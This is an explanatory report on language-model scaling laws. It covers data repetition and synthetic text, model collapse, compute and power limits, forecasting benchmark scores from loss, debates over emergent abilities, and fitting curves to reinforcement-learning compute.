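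According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less. The largest runs anywhere had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so Anthropic seems to have overtaken models trained with more compute, which points to better data or algorithms. How much Anthropic gained from scale is still unclear, because the company could have raised its own compute tenfold and stayed below that limit. OpenAI's steep fall in loss in 2026 is even harder to split between scale and better data or algorithms, because there are no compute figures for it.

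Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which had access to Anthropic's compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why the company's models now improve about twice as fast on well-defined tasks. Steady growth in compute could still account for much of the progress Anthropic was making before it sped up.

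## What happens when text or compute runs short

The scaling laws describe what happens when developers add parameters and new text. They don't predict how much text exists or how many chips a developer can buy, so running out of either would stop developers from scaling further but wouldn't refute the laws. Developers who run short of new text can reuse old text or have a language model write more. Chinchilla's formula doesn't cover those cases, so researchers have fitted new laws for them.

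### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what extra passes through the same text are worth. They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what a token has to teach at each reading, so each repeat is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives the effective data, D′, which is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

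D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R* sets how slowly repeats lose value. The team estimated R* at 15.4, which means each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. D′ then replaces D in Chinchilla's formula.

For a developer who has 10 trillion tokens and keeps the model the same size, the last two columns show how much of the loss from limited text remains, compared with a single pass.

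| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of the last pass | Loss from limited text | The same, if all text were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion | 85% | 63% | 61% |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 106 trillion | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 152 trillion | 8% | 38% | 27% |

Four passes over the same text are almost as good as one pass over four times as much new text. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times the compute but adds only 43% to the effective data. More passes cannot raise the effective data above 164 trillion tokens.

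A direct comparison also supports the result for four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 44 billion tokens four times, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on 178 billion tokens once. According to the team's version of Chinchilla's formula, going from 44 billion to 178 billion different tokens should cut the loss of a model this size by about 4.5%, so repetition delivered nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of new text.

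A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which researchers call overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen in some runs, but left outliers out of the fit because they could not be represented by this formula, in which extra passes never do harm.

### Overfitting and how to limit it

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from repeating data as a separate term. Its simplest formula counts repeated tokens in full as data but adds P·R·N/U to the loss, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes over the data, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. The penalty grows with N/U because a large model can memorise a small text more easily.

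This changes how best to divide compute between model size and passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the full version of the newer formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the one based on their formula had the lower loss, 2.88 compared with 2.96.

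In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on both repeated and new text, then found how much new text gave the same loss as each repeated run. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The 2023 formula gives about 25 passes.

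The best number of passes also depends on the model's size. With one billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the number of unique tokens grew in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong also predict that with 500 million unique tokens, the loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and that using more compute than this makes the model worse.

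That limit applies to one training recipe, and other recipes can get much more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Once they had also retuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the text, loss fell with each increase in model size, following a power law with a floor of 3.43.

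Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, lowered the loss floor further. The team estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit, and that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. The estimate is shaky because it comes from fitting a curve to the predicted endpoints of other curves. But a five-model ensemble that the team actually trained did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Running several models for every user would be expensive, so the team also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an eight-model ensemble. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

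Poorly chosen settings can make scaling appear to fail when training text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million unique tokens, had a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay. Stronger weight decay and retuning lowered the loss to 3.42.

Even with good settings, Chinchilla's formula has the wrong form for a fixed stock of text. It adds separate terms for model size and text, which implies that halving the text raises the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that the increase grew with model size. A formula that links the two terms fitted their runs better and predicted runs left out of the fit more accurately.

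Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, concluded that repeats lose value as the amount of text per parameter grows, but Chai and Xiong measured the opposite. Chai and Xiong suspect the difference comes from the method Qin's team used, which was to infer the value of repeats from a fitted curve. Where such a curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss greatly changes the inferred amount of text. Chai and Xiong found no consistent trend when they tried this method on their own runs, so their direct measurements seem more trustworthy.

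All these experiments are small. The ensemble study used 200 million tokens, about 1/150,000 of the 30 trillion that Microsoft AI used for its base model. The ensemble team repeated its comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage. That result is encouraging, but 1.6 billion tokens is still far fewer than a leading model is trained on.

Leading developers are also unlikely to run out of every kind of text at once. Microsoft AI, for example, had plenty of web pages but repeated its best mathematical text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fits a scaling law for this case, where one part of the training mix is unlimited and the others are scarce.

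### Text written by language models

Besides rewriting existing documents, a language model can write new ones from a list of topics. Researchers call both kinds synthetic text.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of training text, a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and new textbook-style text alone was clearly worse.

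Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether the benefit of rewriting lasts at a larger scale. Their law includes the share of rewritten text and counts the compute spent on rewriting. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with that share, using 33 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. The loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained only on natural text. Rewriting took less than 2% of the compute.

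About a third of this advantage came from one of the 16 test sets, a collection of program code. The model that did the rewriting had trained on far more code than the web pages contained, so its rewrites probably included knowledge that the pages lacked. On two collections of ordinary web pages, the model trained partly on rewrites did slightly worse.

In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues removed most of this outside help. They gave each model a stock of 5 billion tokens, which they had rewritten by a model of the same size trained on the same stock. The rewriter received only 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model. With repetition alone, the loss rose after about three passes. Mixing in rewrites gave a lower loss than the best repetition-only run at every size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the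 compute budget grew eightfold. This is better evidence that rewriting can stretch a limited stock, because the rewriter was trained on little beyond that stock.

Other researchers have found that gains from synthetic text level off. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rewrite each document up to 32 times. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then flattened, a gain equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. When they instead made each document much longer by inserting explanations between its parts, the equivalent rose to 1.80 times, with less sign of flattening. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), synthetic mathematics text followed a scaling law, but the improvement levelled off near 300 billion tokens. The way synthetic text is written may matter as much as the amount. *Generating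 Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports continued gains from models specially trained to write informative text that stays faithful to its source.

Qin and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 600 million parameters and projected that paraphrasing would stop helping at 7 billion or more. The 22-billion-parameter model contradicts this projection. But 10^22 FLOP is only enough to train a model of that size on about 75 billion tokens, or three to four per parameter. Leading developers often use hundreds of tokens per parameter, and paraphrasing could help less at that ratio.

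### Model collapse

Model collapse is a decline in quality that happens when developers train each new generation of models on more and more text written by earlier generations. Suppose a fact appears once in a million documents. A model that writes a million documents may never mention it. If it doesn't, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact. The next generation loses more rare facts in the same way.

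According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if each generation trains only on synthetic text. The paper also cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping models stable. Even without real data, complete collapse can take a very long time. *Position* (2025) calculates that, in a simple model, the expected number of rounds before complete collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of variety. With a million samples per round and a thousand equally likely outcomes, that is on the order of 7 million rounds. Rare outcomes can disappear much sooner, so a model could lose valuable knowledge long before it collapsed completely.

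Researchers disagree about whether adding real text prevents collapse or only limits the damage. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes work in which the error levels off if developers keep the old data and add synthetic data to it. It also cites Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data. The disagreement may be partly about whether to call it collapse when the error levels off but stays higher than it would be with real data.

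The source of synthetic text also matters. In the theory in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if the model that produced the data learned only from stable sources. Kang and colleagues saw no decline from a single round of training on rewritten web pages, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts.

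Developers who rewrite real documents and also train on the originals therefore seem to run little risk. The web is harder to control because it contains a growing amount of unlabelled text from language models. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to reduce such text in their natural data.

### When developers would run out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that training sets will be about as large as the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, though this could happen slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is compute-optimal. Such forecasts have been wrong before. The same team had earlier estimated that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 (cited in Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023).

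The date when text runs out depends only weakly on the size of the stock, because demand grows so quickly. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. If developers divide the extra compute evenly between parameters and text, their training sets double every year. A stock ten times as large as expected would then last only about three years longer. Training on all of it four times would add about two years, and even endless repetition would add only four under the 2023 formula.

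Loss can keep falling after the new text runs out, but it approaches a higher limit than it would with unlimited text. In the study with 200 million tokens, well-tuned single models approached a loss of 3.43 as they grew, while the team estimated a limit of about 1.9 for unlimited text. A developer close to the higher limit would see progress almost stop, as a scaling law fitted to a fixed amount of text predicts.

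### Chips, power and money

Estimates of how fast frontier training compute grows range from less than threefold a year (Ord) to fivefold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The table below starts from 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and assumes fourfold growth a year. It also assumes that each run lasts 100 days on chips that sustain 10^15 operations per second, the rough figure used earlier for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, and that each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling. It bases cost on the $4 million that Magic paid for roughly 10^24 FLOP.

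| Training compute (FLOP) | Year | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2025 | 12,000 | 0.02 gigawatts | $0.4 billion |
| 10^27 | 2027 | 120,000 | 0.2 gigawatts | $4 billion |
| 10^28 | 2028 | 1.2 million | 2.3 gigawatts | $40 billion |
| 10^29 | 2030 | 12 million | 23 gigawatts | $400 billion |

The training run in the last row would need the output of more than twenty large nuclear reactors. Better chips would help, and the largest developers probably already pay less for compute than Magic did. But even if chips became five times as efficient at the same price, a run of 10^29 FLOP would need over 2 million of them, nearly 5 gigawatts and $80 billion. Slower growth would postpone these demands but not reduce them. If the compute used in the largest run tripled each year, it would reach 10^29 FLOP around the end of 2031.

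Developers can spread a training run over several sites if no single site has enough power, or train for longer if they can't get enough chips. But the sites have to exchange updates constantly, and a run that lasts a year ties up chips while better training methods appear.

The text limit would matter at this scale too. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the best split of 10^29 FLOP between model size and data requires about 500 trillion tokens, some 17 times as many as Microsoft AI used. With that much new text, the formula predicts that a thousandfold increase in compute, from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP, would cut the loss from 1.88 to about 1.84, or little more than 2%.

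## Predicting task performance from loss or compute

A thousandfold increase in compute that lowers the loss by only 2% might barely change what a model can do, or it might let the model finish long proofs that it used to get wrong. A developer can't predict which will happen using only a scaling law for loss.

### From compute to loss to score

Researchers first tried to predict task scores directly from parameters, training data or compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that the results were often noisy. Many teams now predict scores in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss from its compute, then convert that loss into a score with a second curve fitted to existing models. This method relies on the finding that models with the same pre-training loss tend to get similar scores, even if one has more parameters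 and the other was trained on more text.

The second curve is usually a sigmoid. On a test with four options per question, a weak model scores about 25% by guessing. The score starts to climb once the loss is low enough, then levels off near full marks. Meta forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model this way. It fitted the second curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small models it trained for the forecast.

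The example below predicts the loss L with the refitted Chinchilla formula, then converts it to a score with an invented sigmoid: score = 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(8(L − 2.1))).

| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 25% |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 27% |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 37% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 56% |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 73% |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 82% |

The loss falls by less at each step, but the score rises by 2, 10, 19, 17 and 9 points. A team that had trained only the three smallest models would see scores of 25%, 27% and 37%, and could tell little from them about how steep the curve will become or where it will level off. Because the loss in the formula cannot fall below 1.82, the score cannot rise above about 93%, however much compute the team uses.

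Errors in the first step carry over into the second. In the earlier fitting example, a measurement error of 0.01 at 10^21 FLOP moved the predicted loss at 10^24 FLOP from 1.96 to either 1.91 or 2.01. The predicted score could then be anywhere from 75% to 87%, even if the sigmoid were exactly right.

### Smooth improvement and sudden jumps

Some tasks require a model to get n tokens right in a row. If it gets each one right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets them all right with probability p^n. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token.

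| Compute (relative) | Accuracy per token | All of 10 tokens right | All of 100 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |

On a test of 50 problems that each need 100 correct tokens, the first three models would probably all score zero. Someone who saw only those scores could not predict that the sixth model would solve half the problems, even though accuracy per token improved at a steady rate from one model to the next.

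In practice, a model's mistakes are not independent. The talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* divides a long task into steps that are all necessary for success, and uses the probability of completing each step given success on the earlier ones. For example, if a model gets each of the first ten tokens right 95% of the time, and each later token right 99.5% of the time when it has made no mistakes so far, it gets all 100 tokens right 38% of the time. If its accuracy stayed at 95%, it would get them all right 0.6% of the time.

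Jumps like these led to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. GPT-3's accuracy on simple arithmetic, for example, stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 training FLOP and then rose sharply.

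Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring rules. They found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched, and the other only if the model rated the correct option highest. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. With larger test sets, they also found that some small models were already doing better than chance.

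Wei's team had considered this explanation in 2022 but thought it incomplete, because some tasks that require only a single choice also showed jumps. And partial credit doesn't help someone who needs the whole proof to be correct. A smoother measure is useful for forecasting if researchers can convert it back into the score they care about. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on programming problems. Taking the logarithm turns p^n into n times the logarithm of p, which removes the apparent jump. But this works only for problems that small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

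Changing the scoring rule has not removed every jump. Lourie and colleagues call some "stubbornly emergent", citing Du and colleagues (2024), among others. Du's team plotted scores against pre-training loss and found that on some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring rules.

Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to jumps because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and the most probable wrong answer 28%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. Schaeffer's team was therefore right that scoring rules can create apparent jumps, but a forecaster can't assume a better rule will always remove them.

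### How often the forecasts work

Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text and found that the models' average error over a set of tasks followed the loss closely. They used the curve error = ε − k·e^(−γL), where L is the loss, ε is roughly the error rate of a model that guesses, and k and γ come from the fit. Lourie and colleagues then plotted performance against loss for each of the 46 tasks in that study and sorted the plots by shape.

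Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend, or stayed near chance before rising suddenly. These were ordinary tasks from well-known benchmarks, not ones chosen for unusual behavior.

The text used to measure loss also affected how models compared. Lourie's team compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both web-based collections. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely ending to a passage, both groups followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on program code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training collection looked better.

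The team also compared ten tasks that appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and found clearly different trends on three of them:

- On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in the other. Gadre's team had offered fewer answer choices.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible only in the study whose models covered a wider range of losses.
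- On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, performance improved in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 failures came from experiments that were too small. A task whose performance jumps late may also follow a sigmoid, which researchers could fit once they had models on its steep part. The 39% is therefore closer to the success rate a developer might expect from applying a standard method to small models than to the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. Such a low rate is still a serious problem, because scaling laws are meant to predict a large model's performance before it is trained.

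The reversals are harder to fix, because a better formula can't help if the direction of the trend depends on the number of answer choices or the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues hope that better techniques will eventually make the forecasts reliable. Until then, they advise researchers to check the trend on every task and in their own setup. Averaging over many tasks should also help, though an average can hide the one ability the developer cares about.

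### The best score at a given amount of compute

Some studies have had more success predicting scores from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute, as long as the training recipe was tightly controlled. Zhang's team wanted a forecast that covered many different recipes, so it asked what score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute after all later training.

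The team used scores for about 5,000 models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and evaluated more than 2,000 others itself. For each benchmark, it fitted a sigmoid to the logarithm of compute so that 98% of models scored below the curve. This boundary approximates the best attainable score without depending on a single outlier. It then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025.

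| Benchmark | What it tests | Best attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary hold over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Mostly, but not at first |
| BBH | Varied difficult tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
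| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

"Yes" means that the share of newer models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a boundary that was far too high would have 100% of the models below it and still pass. Knowing the compute helped modestly. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On a second measure, which also penalises a boundary for being too high, the sigmoid's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

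The team also checked each boundary only at levels of compute that both periods covered. The results therefore show that the relationship was fairly stable over time, but they don't show that small models can predict the scores of much larger ones. Better evidence of stability comes from about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. On most tasks, even the best of these models scored below the old boundaries, and the main exceptions were in mathematics.

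Mathematics and knowledge seem to depend on scale in different ways. In a separate fit based on parameter count and release date, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period studied, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Base models scored close to this limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. This suggests that later training can teach a small model to use what it knows, but can't easily add the knowledge that a larger model learns during pre-training.

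The rise in mathematics could be partly due to test questions leaking into training data. Zhang's team compared models' scores on the 2025 AIME competition with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, and found no clear sign that models released after the competition did unexpectedly well on it. The comparison used 90 models and can't rule out a modest effect. It also can't detect leaks of MATH-500, because all the models were released after that set.

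These findings are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Zhang's team found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best scores among finished models rose much more consistently. Taking the best of many models hides individual failures. A developer can use the boundary as a rough target for a compute budget, but a particular model may fall well short of it.

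Compute is less certain to remain a good predictor. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had improved so quickly that a model's training compute is now a much worse indicator of its capability than its loss is. His company's figures show that loss alone is also not enough to predict task performance.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group, that version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o scores 128.8 and o3 scores 147.1, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. That is still more than the top public score rises in a typical year.

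Anthropic's comparison includes several other models. Its loss figures for Claude are comparable only with one another.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's internal ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

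If GPT-4o and o3 share a base model, the 22-point gap between them comes from what OpenAI added afterwards, mainly reinforcement learning that taught o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, which had no such training, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, so a better base model does seem to help. But it scored 12 points less than o3 despite its lower loss. Ranking the models by loss alone would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 above o3.

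The public index shows the same thing on a larger scale. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by only 6.

Ivanov tested how well loss predicts scores among reasoning models, using his 19 open-weight models, which range from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the predicted ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, and his figure of 52% is the ratio of the first rate to the second.

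Loss therefore helps predict a reasoning model's score, but the relationship between them changes over time. A model released two years later with the same loss would have an ECI about 14 points higher. Release date is a proxy for other changes, which could include better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, imitation of stronger models or training aimed at popular benchmarks, and Ivanov's method can't separate their effects. His result was similar when he varied the method, though some variations, such as using models from only one developer, changed it more.

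Ivanov's estimate also leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning, because all 19 models already had it. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 18 points on the public index in 11 months at nearly constant loss, about three times Ivanov's yearly rate. He is unsure whether his estimate applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on loss pushed developers to put more effort into later training.

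The opposite problem appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the ECI and METR's index did not speed up to match. In METR's December note, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested that better use of output tokens explains the mismatch. Techkoll reports that they point out that both indices let models use these tokens flexibly. Good reasoning at length can therefore make up for a weaker base model.

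An invented example shows what this explanation requires. Suppose each fall of 0.02 in OpenAI's loss adds one point to the index. Lower loss then adds about 1 point a year at the old rate of 0.022 a year, and about 8 at the new rate of 0.156. If the index rises by 14 points a year throughout, the yearly gain from better use of output tokens must have dropped from 13 points to 6 just as the loss began to fall faster. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and chips from reasoning to pre-training. Without some such link, it would be quite a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out.

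The effect of a lower loss on task performance is hard to estimate. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points more on Anthropic's index. At that rate, the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 would have added more than 50 points a year. But GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, scored 176.4, only 27 points more than o3, which came out 19 months earlier. Slower progress in reasoning can't explain a shortfall that large. Either much of GPT-4.5's advantage had some cause other than its loss, or the recent fall in loss on OpenAI's code overstates how much its base models improved at other tasks. The index could also distort the comparison, because its statistical model sets the size of a point, and ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down.

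If METR's explanation is right, the two-step method needs another input for reasoning models. A developer could test every model with limits of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 output tokens and fit a separate curve from loss to score for each limit. The curve for the lowest limit should change least from one generation to the next, because that limit leaves the least room for long reasoning. If that curve changed as much as the others, better use of output tokens could not be the main reason newer models score higher at the same loss.

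## How to fit a curve to reinforcement learning compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) probably accounts for most of the large gap between o3's scores and GPT-4o's, so pre-training loss can't explain that gap. To forecast what more RL would add, researchers need a second curve that plots performance, usually measured as a pass rate, against RL compute.

### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of how RL scales in language models. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Their standard training step works like this:

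1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems, or 768 answers in all. Each answer can have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
2. A program ignores the reasoning and compares the final result with the known one. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so each right answer gets 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5.
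4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in answers with positive numbers more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. The adjusted model then writes the next answers.

If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every number in the third step is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes this comparison within a group of answers as the core of GRPO, the most common method in published research on reasoning models.

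Generating answers takes most of the hardware. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and 16 updated the model. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, which include idle time. Better scheduling can therefore improve the curve even if the model learns no more from each answer.

### What OpenAI's o1 charts show

The idea that RL gains are log-linear goes back to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1. The announcement plots AIME accuracy, with one attempt per problem, against RL compute in one chart and against the compute used while answering in another. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, and in both the dots rise in a nearly straight line.

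OpenAI wrote that performance "consistently improves" with more RL and with more time spent thinking, and that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pre-training. It didn't give a formula, and readers inferred the log-linear law by eye from the plotted points.

The compute axes have no numbers, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out, so readers can estimate ratios of compute but not amounts. OpenAI also didn't explain what it counted as training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the axis on a later OpenAI chart, which includes both o1 and o3, most likely shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on that chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored around 25% on the AIME, which would be very unlikely if the axis showed total training compute. A tenfold increase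 on such a chart may therefore be a small increase in total training compute.

It is also unclear whether the dots in the training chart come from one run or several, and whether the model could think for longer later in training. Thinking time matters because OpenAI's other chart shows that longer thinking alone raises accuracy. The AIME has only 15 problems, so reliably solving one more adds almost 7 percentage points.

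Even a perfectly straight line would be weak evidence about how RL works. Forethought notes that sampling many answers from an ordinary model and keeping the best also gives a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used a sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

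An S-shaped curve is plausible given how the training step works. The model learns little from problems it almost never solves, because they rarely produce a reward, or from problems it already solves almost every time. Progress should be fastest when the model solves problems some of the time. Problems that it never solves would keep its average success rate below 100%.

For example, suppose R0 is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The last column extends a straight line through the first three scores.

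| GPU-hours | Share of possible gain | Sigmoid | Log-linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 90,000 | 90% | 56% | 60% |
| 270,000 | 96% | 58.6% | 70% |

The sigmoid and the line fit the first three scores equally well. Doubling the run from 30,000 to 60,000 hours would separate them by only 2 points, at 54% for the sigmoid and 56% for the line. By 270,000 hours the gap is more than 11 points, and the line would reach 100% at about 7.3 million hours.

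Assuming a sigmoid doesn't solve the problem, because small errors in the early scores change the fitted ceiling a lot. A sigmoid fitted to the first three scores would have a ceiling of 70% if the team had measured 39% instead of 40% at 10,000 hours, and 56% if it had measured 41%.

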